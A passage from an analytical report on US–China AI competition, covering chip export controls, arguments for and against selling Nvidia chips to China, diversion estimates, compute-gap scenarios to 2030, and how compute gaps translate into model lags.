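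Belfield suggests that if the United States insisted on working alone, its allies could start a joint project with Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and European money. He cites reports from 2024 that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. The threat has limits, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence against China, and Belfield expects allies to strongly prefer an American-led project. But even if their own project came second, the supplies they kept for it would slow the American one relative to China's.

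Supplying allies freely also makes it harder to deny chips to China. Chips could be diverted through any country that receives large numbers of them, and that country's data centres can rent computing time to Chinese customers. Belfield suggests a register of advanced chips, random audits and chips that can confirm their location. He also describes a stronger safeguard, a chip that slows down or stops unless an outside party keeps renewing a digital certificate. Whoever issued the certificates could then shut down an ally's data centre, so governments that want sovereign AI have good reason to refuse such chips, even if they support denying chips to China.

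### What has to hold

The strategy depends on compute remaining decisive. Belfield writes that his proposals would be much less compelling if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if developers could train frontier models with far fewer chips or across scattered data centres. The controls also have to slow China more than they encourage it to build its own supplies. American companies have to spend the time they gain on safety, and Amodei does not expect them to do so under commercial competition without common rules. Allies have to keep valuing American supply and protection more than the sales to China they give up.

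The strategy also requires China to accept falling behind without resorting to force. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan before their advantage became permanent. Nearly all the chips that give the United States its lead come from Taiwan, so a war there would cut off the supply to the United States and its allies too.

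## The case for selling widely, and the case that no lead lasts

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wants the United States to lead in AI, but he thinks it will lose the lead if it refuses to sell chips to China. In his view, a country stays ahead when the rest of the world builds on its technology. David Sacks, an investor who became President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, made much the same case inside the White House. Other critics of restriction care little about sales. They think that knowledge about AI spreads too fast for any country to keep a lead, or that China and the United States are pursuing different goals in AI.

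### What Huang and Sacks propose

Huang's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), lists three principles: the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers, and open models matter to American innovation. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports him telling House members that week that national security requires some limits, but that a total ban would push China to expand its own industry. Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, reports that Sacks opposed selling China the best chips but called the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls, a "deprecated chip".

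Part of the case for selling widely is economic. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* reports an interview in which Huang said that sales abroad bring the country revenue, taxes and jobs. Revenue also pays for the design of the next chip. But Nvidia had just announced record quarterly earnings, and its forecast included no sales to China, so it can evidently pay for its research without selling there.

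The argument is stronger when applied to Huawei. In a radio interview (Hewitt, 2025, *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*), Sacks explained that the administration would let China buy the H200, an older Nvidia chip, because each sale takes revenue that Huawei could use to expand. China is the world's second-largest chip market, and Sacks expected that Huawei, if it had that market to itself, would grow large enough to export cheap chips everywhere.

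Huang believes this is already happening. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Huawei had just had a record year and that many Chinese chip companies had gone public. Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, reports his claim that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero. That figure can only describe sales at the time, since foreign chips still made up more than half of the Chinese market across 2025.

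Chinese experts agree with Huang that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which would like the controls to end whatever their effect. But China's ambition is older than the controls, as Anthropic argues. Chan dates China's plan to lead every major part of the chip industry to 2014.

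### How lock-in works

Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a software platform for programming them, and many tools and libraries built on it. Developers learn CUDA because the tools are good, and they tune their models to run well on Nvidia's chips. A company that wants to change chips then has to rewrite and retune its code. If a developer publishes a model tuned for Nvidia's chips, people who download it get the best results on those chips and have a reason to buy them. More buyers then attract more developers.

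Sacks compares this to an app store, which becomes more valuable as more people write apps for it. Huang's examples are x86 and Arm, processor designs that have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them. He told Patel that replacing a computing platform takes enormous time and effort, whereas a driver can easily switch to another make of car.

Huang says half the world's AI developers are in China. He expects that if they cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will tune their open models for Huawei's, and that use of Huawei's chips will then spread with those models to India, the Middle East, Africa and South-East Asia. GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy* reports that he told investors in 2025 that the race was about "which stack the world runs". A stack is the whole set of chips and software that an AI system needs.

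Patel doubted that lock-in is so strong. Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. Tesla and Apple sold excellent cars and phones in China for years, but Chinese rivals overtook them there. Huang replied that moving a model to other chips takes a lot of work. Both could be right, because a frontier laboratory can pay engineers to do that work and a small company usually cannot. Lock-in would then be stronger for small buyers than for the few large laboratories that matter most to the model gap.

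### When the buyer wants to leave

Lock-in fails when a buyer values being safe from a cut-off more than the cost of switching plus the loss from using a worse chip. Nvidia's software raises the cost of switching, and its better chips increase the loss from using a rival's. Every new American control, or threat of one, increases the value of being safe from a cut-off.

Beijing can also push companies towards Chinese chips. Huang complained in November 2025 that it was subsidising electricity for companies that ran them, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). The subsidy partly makes up for the chips being worse than Nvidia's. Chan reports that Huawei's newest Ascend chips work more like Nvidia's, which makes switching easier. Above all, the Chinese government can overrule companies that would rather stay with Nvidia.

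The H200 tested this when Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales to China. Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that four days later Sacks, citing news reports, said "They're rejecting our chips". He told Hewitt the following week that China wanted independence in semiconductors, as the United States had in energy, and that Beijing understood the American strategy. This is a serious problem for the strategy, because a government that understands lock-in has good reason to refuse the chips. Matt Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that President Xi Jinping had instructed the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies.

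Chinese companies were keener than their government to buy American chips. American regulators approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba and Tencent, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The approvals don't show how many chips were delivered, and in November 2026 Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China. The policy lasted less than a year, which was too short to show whether Chinese developers would have stayed with CUDA.

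Even if China did become dependent, the United States might find the dependence hard to use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has talked of getting China "addicted" to American technology. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H20 discusses how addicted China would let itself become, and whether Washington could exploit it. Washington would have to threaten to stop sales. The threat would affect only future purchases, since chips China already had would keep working, and it would give every other foreign customer a reason to look for a second supplier. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H200, the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch calls the whole idea ridiculous. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, mentions that selling might also make China less likely to start a war in Taiwan, because China would rely on chips made there.

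### What China gains from the chips

Selling chips to China also has a direct drawback, which Patel pressed Huang to admit. Anthropic had just withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, so that American companies could fix the flaws first. With more chips, Patel argued, a Chinese laboratory might have built such a model sooner and run many more copies of it. He thought any extra compute would help China, whether or not it passed a particular threshold.

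Huang answered that China already had enough compute to train a model like Mythos, and that it had plenty of electricity, so it could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He thought talks between American and Chinese researchers would do more for safety. Patel saw a tension between Huang's claims that China would choose Nvidia's chips because they were much better and that it would manage just as well without them. Huang replied that people who cannot get the better product take the one they can get. That explains why Huawei is growing, but it also implies that Chinese laboratories have to work with worse chips in the meantime. The resulting delay may be valuable if the next few years are decisive, as Patel suggested, but much less so if the competition lasts for decades.

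### Nvidia's commercial interest

Nvidia has as much to gain from sales as Anthropic has from a ban. Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion in 2025, and the controls forced his company to write off billions of dollars of chips it could not sell elsewhere. Brown reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* that one senator said Huang was not the person to ask for objective advice on the subject. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Mowshowitz calls him an unreliable narrator.

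Huang's record supports some of this distrust. For years he said confidently that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China (CBS News, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*, 2026). He now accepts that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He also says Americans should get chips first, yet Nvidia opposed the GAIN Act, a bill that would have required companies to meet American demand before selling to China.

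Some people who don't sell chips agree with him. *Keeping NVIDIA Chips Out of China Could Be a Gift to Beijing* (Bolt, 2026), an article on a conservative website, presents a version of the argument made by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril.

By December 2026 the argument for selling widely was losing support in Washington. Oren Cass, an economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, told Congress in January that denying advanced compute to adversaries was a matter of national security, then revealed that he had copied the words from the Trump administration. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chaired Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's hearing, wanted the door to China "slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expect further restrictions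 even though Huang, who resigned in November, is back in charge of Nvidia.

### Whether any lead lasts

Huang's case depends on a lead in software and standards lasting a long time. Other sceptics doubt that any lead in AI will last. Some of their best evidence comes from Huang himself, who told Patel that better transistors improve computing by about 25% a year, while better algorithms can improve it tenfold. If most progress comes from ideas, a country will find it hard to keep its advantage, because researchers publish papers, change jobs and study each other's models. DeepSeek, for example, developed a method called sparse attention, which reduces the work a model does on long texts. Chan notes that Z.ai, a competitor, has adopted the method.

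Forecasters have underestimated this spread before. In an interview reported in Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*, Sacks said people thought Chinese models were years behind until DeepSeek's success in early 2025, when they realised the gap was only months. Chan expects export controls to slow China in the near term but not to stop its progress in the long run.

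Supporters of controls reply that chips spread far more slowly than ideas. A good researcher can understand a new method in days, but copying an EUV lithography machine takes many years. A Shenzhen laboratory has built a prototype, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably still years away. As long as China lacks such machines, its laboratories may know everything American ones do but be unable to use it on the same scale.

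A rough calculation shows how far behind a country with less compute could be even if every new idea reached both countries at once. Suppose that a model's ability depends only on compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If one country has *R* times the other's compute, and in both countries compute grows *g*-fold a year and efficiency *m*-fold, the follower is ln *R* / ln(*gm*) years behind. The compute gap is sevenfold, and Aschenbrenner estimates that methods become about three times as efficient each year. If compute also triples each year, which is an invented figure, the follower is about 11 months behind. If compute does not grow, the lag is about 21 months.

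So the spread of ideas alone would not erase the American lead. But the measured gap between released models is three to four months, much shorter than either result. Smuggled and rented chips, distillation and the division of American compute among several companies may explain why the gap is so short despite the large American lead in chips.

The calculation also assumes that both sides progress equally fast. Proponents of the "dominance doctrine", described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), reject this assumption. They expect that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's better systems will improve faster and the gap will keep growing. The paper contrasts this with two other views. People who expect AI to replace much human work without overturning the balance of power have less reason to think that a short lead is decisive.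 People who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence see little value in winning, because the winner would lose control too.

### Whether it is a race

The word "race" may also mislead. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers are trying to put AI to use, not to reach AGI. Their 2017 national AI plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative aim to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government. Robotics is a priority, and the Chinese company Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan thinks the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and a race to AGI mattered. But if the advantage goes to the country that makes the most use of AI, chip controls protect only part of the American lead.

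Some Chinese companies do not share their government's priorities. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's main objective. Pottinger notes that Xi has called technology the "main battleground" of geostrategic competition. Beijing could also change its priorities if an American company seemed close to AGI.

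Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a finish line, which here would be the power to dominate every other country. They doubt that AGI would provide this power and do not think a race to AGI has begun. They also think that haste increases the risk of catastrophe, including for the winner, and that if one country decides to race, its rivals become more likely to race too.

Their objection changes the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of a race rely on. In the earlier example, suppose the dangers of haste reduce the score for racing alone from 4 to 2, below the 3 that each country scores if both hold back. Each country then does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to race if it expects its rival to race, so a mistaken belief that China is racing could start the race. If the United States held back because it mistakenly believed China would too, it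 would get the worst score, 0.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore want governments to influence those expectations through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. Some Chinese scientists also favour cooperation. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western researchers in the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed international "red lines" for AI development.

### The positions compared

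The table compares Aschenbrenner's national project, the allied strategy of Amodei and Belfield, the sales strategy of Huang and Sacks, and the doubts about races and lasting leads on the six points where they disagree.

| Disputed point | National project | Deny China, supply allies | Sell widely | No lasting lead, or no race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Gather as many as possible in one project | Share chips and chipmaking tools among allies, keep both from China | Sell China older chips, offer Americans the newest first | Controls slow China for a time but do not stop it |
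| Model access | Keep weights and methods secret | Test models before release, curb distillation | Support open models that run best on American chips | Secrecy gains little, because ideas spread anyway |
| Talent | Bring the best researchers together under strict vetting | Draw on researchers from all allied countries | Keep Chinese developers on American software | Both countries have strong researchers, so neither can monopolise ideas |
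| Allies | Admit a few close ones | Essential, because they control key supplies | Customers who may turn to Huawei if rules are too strict | Cooperate on safety with China as well as with allies |
| Centralisation | One state-directed project | Licensed private companies (Amodei) or one allied project (Belfield) | Private companies compete | No race that would justify a national project |
| How long a lead must last | Perhaps months for military power, about two years for safety | Long enough to slow down by a year or two | Decades, through software and standards | Any lead is temporary, or is not the right goal |

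## Can a compute lead be held by controlling chips?

Chip controls are the longest-running American restriction on AI, and their results have been mixed. American firms still have six or seven times as much compute as Chinese firms, but Chinese developers have gained access to large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips, some in China and some abroad that they use remotely. In November 2026 the US government moved to block this remote access. How much the compute gap now widens will depend at first on enforcement, and later in the decade on how many AI chips China can make.

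### Four years of chip controls

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, traces the controls to a rule of 7 October 2022. The rule restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment, as well as supplies for Chinese supercomputers.

In October 2023 the bureau extended the rules beyond China's borders. Sellers needed a licence to supply controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The requirement also covered those companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese company could not legally avoid it by opening an office in Malaysia.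 In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance repeating the requirement, amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies had bought high-end chips through foreign offices (Quartz, 2026).

Later rules were meant to limit China's ability to make its own chips. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of more chipmaking equipment. Contract chipmakers were another gap in the controls, since TSMC had made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy. Together these dies have about as much compute as a million Nvidia H100s, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an article by the RAND analyst Lennart Heim.

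In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a Foundry Due Diligence Rule for contract chipmakers and a much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for chip exports based on those tiers. Together, the two rules would have closed off China's access to advanced computing, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Trump administration kept the foundry rule but announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. On the same day, the administration warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate American export law.

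In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its controls on chip sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* covers the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The bureau had presumed it would refuse licences for these sales, but now promised to judge each application on its merits. It capped shipments of each type of chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters had to certify that the sales would not leave American buyers short, and Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. Sales never reached the cap, because Beijing discouraged them and Nvidia stopped them in November.

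### What the November 2026 rule does

The bureau filed its next major rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that the bureau used a procedure for urgent cases that let it skip the usual consultation.

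The rule mainly targets remote access. Previously, a data centre in Malaysia with a non-Chinese owner could buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese laboratory, and the industry generally treated this as legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. Operators that already had such customers when the rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing future supplies.

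Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance. The bureau calculates this measure of chip speed by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800 on Nvidia's published specifications, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is enough for a small laboratory's experiments but far too few to train a frontier model. The bureau adds up a customer's use across sites that work together as one system, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several such sites.

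The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Shipments to American companies' data centres there are exempt if the exporter reports them. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, and the bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

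The last main change concerns chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, a factory must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless it has grounds to think otherwise. One such ground is that the bureau has approved the designer, and there were several others. The new rule removes some of these grounds for designers in countries to which AI chips can be exported only with a licence, and for foreign subsidiaries of companies based there. This will make it harder for a Chinese designer to order processors from TSMC or Samsung through an affiliate in a third country.

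The rule leaves Chinese companies several ways to get compute. Chips in the United States have not been exported, so Chinese companies can still build data centres there and use them from China, as Nanos and colleagues point out. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. The same chips can train language models, and a data centre would have to monitor what its customers run to tell the difference. A Chinese laboratory could also rent chips through a front company that hides its ownership. The bureau will review applications for remote access case by case, without a presumption of refusal, so a president who wanted a deal with Beijing could license a great deal of rented compute without changing the rule.

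### How many restricted chips reached China

SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Nanos and colleagues work, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The public part of its evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records a server's first destination, while China records where the server was made. If a server goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. China's figure for the value of servers imported from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for servers exported to China.

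Such mismatches are common, and this trade category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues looked at prices. Servers routed through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary machines. The average jumped in 2026 and passed that of servers going to the United States. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the suspicious trade was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026, not counting chips that stayed in Malaysia and served Chinese customers from there.

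As a rough calculation, if each server cost $400,000 and held eight chips, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips. They would draw between 0.2 and 0.4 gigawatts, depending on how much of the power for cooling and other server parts is counted. The visible trade of 2026 therefore explains at most about a quarter of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years and from chips re-exported from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest source. They rely on private data for much of this. The trade figures are strong evidence that diversion was large, but the total is much less certain.

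The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies AI computing. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, its export blacklist, on 23 November 2026. The department also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and will deny any licence application by default, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Johnson mentions reports that the company made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia.

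Better export rules would not have helped much in the Megaspeed case if the agency in charge was unwilling to use the ones it had. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by the China research firm Rhodium Group, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the export bureau. The listing then stalled for months, even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed for it. The department acted only after the press had exposed Jensen Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

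Renting became more important after the United States cracked down on smuggling in late 2025. The clearest example is Moonshot. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information, the company got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and those chips were vital to training Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in the summer of 2026. Moonshot has since abandoned a $150 million deal for newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

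The rule began to affect the market before the 90 days were up. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for such projects. Companies' caution may therefore make up for some of the Commerce Department's lack of enforcement, at least while the scandal is fresh.

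### What enforcement could achieve by 2030

Rhodium Group modelled two American policies. It defines the compute gap as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Including rented compute gives a better measure of what Chinese laboratories can use than counting only the chips inside China.

Under tight enforcement, the United States curbs remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Under a transactional policy, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through large American cloud companies. Rhodium Group thinks either policy requires Washington to stop smuggling and unregulated renting first. Each policy has two possible outcomes for 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

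| American policy | Chinese chip production | Compute gap in 2027 | Compute gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight enforcement | Weak growth | 12x | 17x |
| Tight enforcement | Strong growth | 12x | 5x |
| Transactional | Weak growth | 7x | 5x |
| Transactional | Strong growth | 7x | 3x |

Under tight enforcement, the gap would double in a single year, from 6x to 12x. The difference between the policies also indirectly shows how much China depends on American chips. If the American total is the same in both cases, Chinese firms in 2027 would have about two-fifths less compute at a gap of 12x than at 7x. They would otherwise buy or rent that compute with the US government's permission.

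By 2030, China's chip production affects how much compute it has as much as American policy does. With the American total that year set at 100 units, China has about 6 units under tight enforcement if its production grows weakly, and 20 if it grows strongly. Under the transactional policy, the figures are 20 and 33. Strong production and access to American compute each add about 14 units to China's total.

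These numbers help to test Huang's argument that controls drive China to build its own industry. If he is entirely right, Chinese production grows strongly under tight enforcement and weakly if American companies keep selling. The gap in 2030 is then 5x either way, but tight enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in the years before. If China instead expands at the same pace whatever Washington does, tight enforcement leaves a larger gap in every case. On this measure, selling at best matches tight enforcement by 2030. Huang could still be right about later years, since a strong Chinese chip industry would keep growing and could export to other countries.

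Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of rival White House advisers will probably produce a policy somewhere between the two. That could be worse than following either one consistently, because Beijing would keep building its own chip supply while the United States gained neither a 12x compute gap nor a dependent customer.

### Whether China can make enough chips

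Small differences in annual growth separate the best and worst outcomes for China. The gap in compute would narrow from 12x in 2027 to 5x in 2030 if Chinese compute grew about a third faster than American compute each year, and widen to 17x if it grew about a tenth slower.

China starts well behind in chips. In congressional testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith estimated that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best in June 2026, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip at the time, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. According to Parekh, Nvidia's total chip output provides more than 25 times as much AI compute as Huawei's in 2026.

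Huawei's past sales also make China's own factories look more productive than they are, because dies that TSMC made for Huawei went into its Ascend chips. SMIC has to use older lithography machines to replace that supply. *Escape Velocity*, by the market research firm Futurum Group, describes SMIC as limited to the equivalent of TSMC's 7-nanometre generation and early versions of its 5-nanometre one. Until China has a working EUV machine, SMIC will find it easier to add factories than to make each chip much better.

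Memory may hold China back even more than processors. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a shortage of HBM limits how many finished chips Huawei can sell, however many processors are made. Futurum Group considers HBM supply the binding limit on China's AI build-out. CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, is about one generation behind in HBM. Futurum expects China to produce the next generation, HBM4, by 2028, and competitive processors in 2027 or 2028.

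By Futurum Group's figures, CXMT's supply grows 20.6-fold over 11 quarters and Huawei's 13.9-fold over nine, or roughly threefold a year for each. Even that rate would only keep the gap where it was if American compute also tripled each year. China's compute would have to grow about fourfold a year for the gap to reach 5x by 2030. That could happen if memory stopped being a limit, since processor factories would no longer have to wait for it. The December 2024 controls on HBM are therefore among the most valuable, and they depend on South Korea's cooperation.

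### Money and electricity

Chinese companies also need to pay for the chips. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) cites an earlier Rhodium Group survey of 13 listed Chinese technology firms, which forecasts that their capital spending on AI will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) and reach $193 billion in 2027. Even so, China is spending only 15% to 20% as much as the United States on AI infrastructure. This five- to sevenfold gap is close to the present gap in compute.

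Revenue from the firms' AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's spending. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent now have negative cash flows, and investors have become more cautious. An index of Chinese technology shares fell 43% between late July and November. Private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the survey, thinks finance will probably limit China more than export controls will in the long run.

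If he is right, China would find it hard to hold the American lead to 5x in 2030 with its own chips. SMIC's chips cost more to make than comparable ones from TSMC, so China would have to spend more than a fifth of the American total to have a fifth of the compute. Holding the lead to 3x would be harder still, because Chinese companies would have to pay for both American compute and a large domestic industry. Beijing can relax the limit by paying for factories that no private investor would, and may do so if it treats chips as a matter of security.

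Electricity is China's main advantage, but it is of no use without chips to run on it. Suppose that Chinese chips needed three times as much power as American ones for the same work (an invented figure). At a compute gap of 12x, China's AI data centres would still use only a quarter as much electricity as American ones. China can easily generate that much, so at a gap this wide it would run short of chips long before it ran short of power.

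Electricity is more of a constraint in the United States, where data centres often wait years for permits and grid connections. Rhodium Group notes a growing public backlash against new data centres before the November 2026 elections. If the United States builds more slowly, its compute lead will shrink even without any improvement in China, and export controls cannot prevent that.

### What China can do in return

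China supplies most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and factory machines. It has already used this supply to weaken chip controls. In September 2025 the United States issued an "Affiliates Rule", which extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. The rule would have made it harder for listed Chinese companies to buy chips through subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced new restrictions on rare earths and magnets. After Trump met Xi, China suspended its restrictions and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.

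Washington suspended a measure against diversion for a year in exchange for minerals, which suggests that China can pressure it into giving up some controls. The November 2026 rule came a week after that suspension was due to end and days before Trump went to Shenzhen to meet Xi again. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

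China can also use the shortage to build up its own chip industry. Parekh reports that Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips, which leaves Chinese laboratories with less compute now but gives Huawei and its Chinese competitors the market. Beijing seems prepared to accept a wider gap for a few years if that makes strong domestic production more likely by 2030. American policymakers would miss this if they considered only the gap in 2027.

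### How many months a compute gap is worth

A compute gap affects the model gap only through the time the follower needs to catch up. If both countries use the same methods, the follower lags by ln *r* / ln *G* years, where *r* is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's and *G* is the yearly growth factor of effective compute (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods).

If, for example, hardware grows 4.5-fold and methods become three times as efficient each year, *G* is 13.5. A compute gap of 6x then gives a lag of about eight months, and a gap of 12x gives a lag of between 11 and 12 months. Each doubling of the gap adds a little over three months. Across Rhodium Group's outcomes for 2030, the lag would range from five months at 3x to 13 months at 17x. A policy that determines whether China has a third or a seventeenth of the American compute total would therefore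 change the lag by about eight months.

The result depends on *G*, which should be the follower's growth rate because the follower has to catch up. If Chinese hardware grows threefold a year, as Futurum Group's figures for Huawei and CXMT suggest, and methods also improve threefold, *G* is 9. The lag then rises to about 10 months for a 6x gap and about 14 for a 12x gap. If controls held Chinese hardware growth to 1.5-fold a year, *G* would be 4.5 and a 12x gap would mean a lag of 20 months. Slowing China's growth can therefore add more time than widening the gap once. Automated AI research would shorten the lag. If methods improved sixfold a year and hardware grew 4.5-fold, the lag for a 12x gap would fall to nine months, although each month would contain more progress.

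All these results are longer than the three to four months by which released Chinese models trail American ones. With *G* at 13.5, a lag that short corresponds to a compute gap of only about 2x. The lag is shorter partly because several competing laboratories share the American compute and use much of it to serve customers. A Chinese laboratory with fewer customers can put a larger share of its compute into its next model. It also needs less compute because it can see which approaches worked for American laboratories and skip many of the experiments that failed.

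Distillation probably explains some of the rest. According to Parekh, DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the gap was about three to six months and could widen to nine if American companies stopped distillation completely. The formula also gives nine months for a compute gap of 7x. The match may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that Chinese laboratories have used American models to make up for chips they lack.

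The November rule will take time to affect the model gap. Chips already in China will keep working, and existing data centres abroad can serve Chinese customers until at least mid-February 2027. Chinese models released in early 2027 may still have been trained on those chips, so a narrow gap then would not prove that the controls had failed. The effect should appear later that year, when Chinese laboratories need larger clusters for their next models and have to find them in China.

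## Does withholding models keep a model lead?

A laboratory can withhold a model by keeping it in-house, by offering it only to chosen customers, or by selling access while hiding the weights and the reasoning behind the answers. All three make the model harder to copy, but they do much less to stop a rival that can build something similar with its own researchers and published methods. The DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the gap would be nine months without distillation, instead of three to six, which implies that withholding extends a lead by a few months.

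### How a rival catches up without equal compute

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Companies with so little compute can stay within months of the frontier only by not repeating work that others have already paid for.

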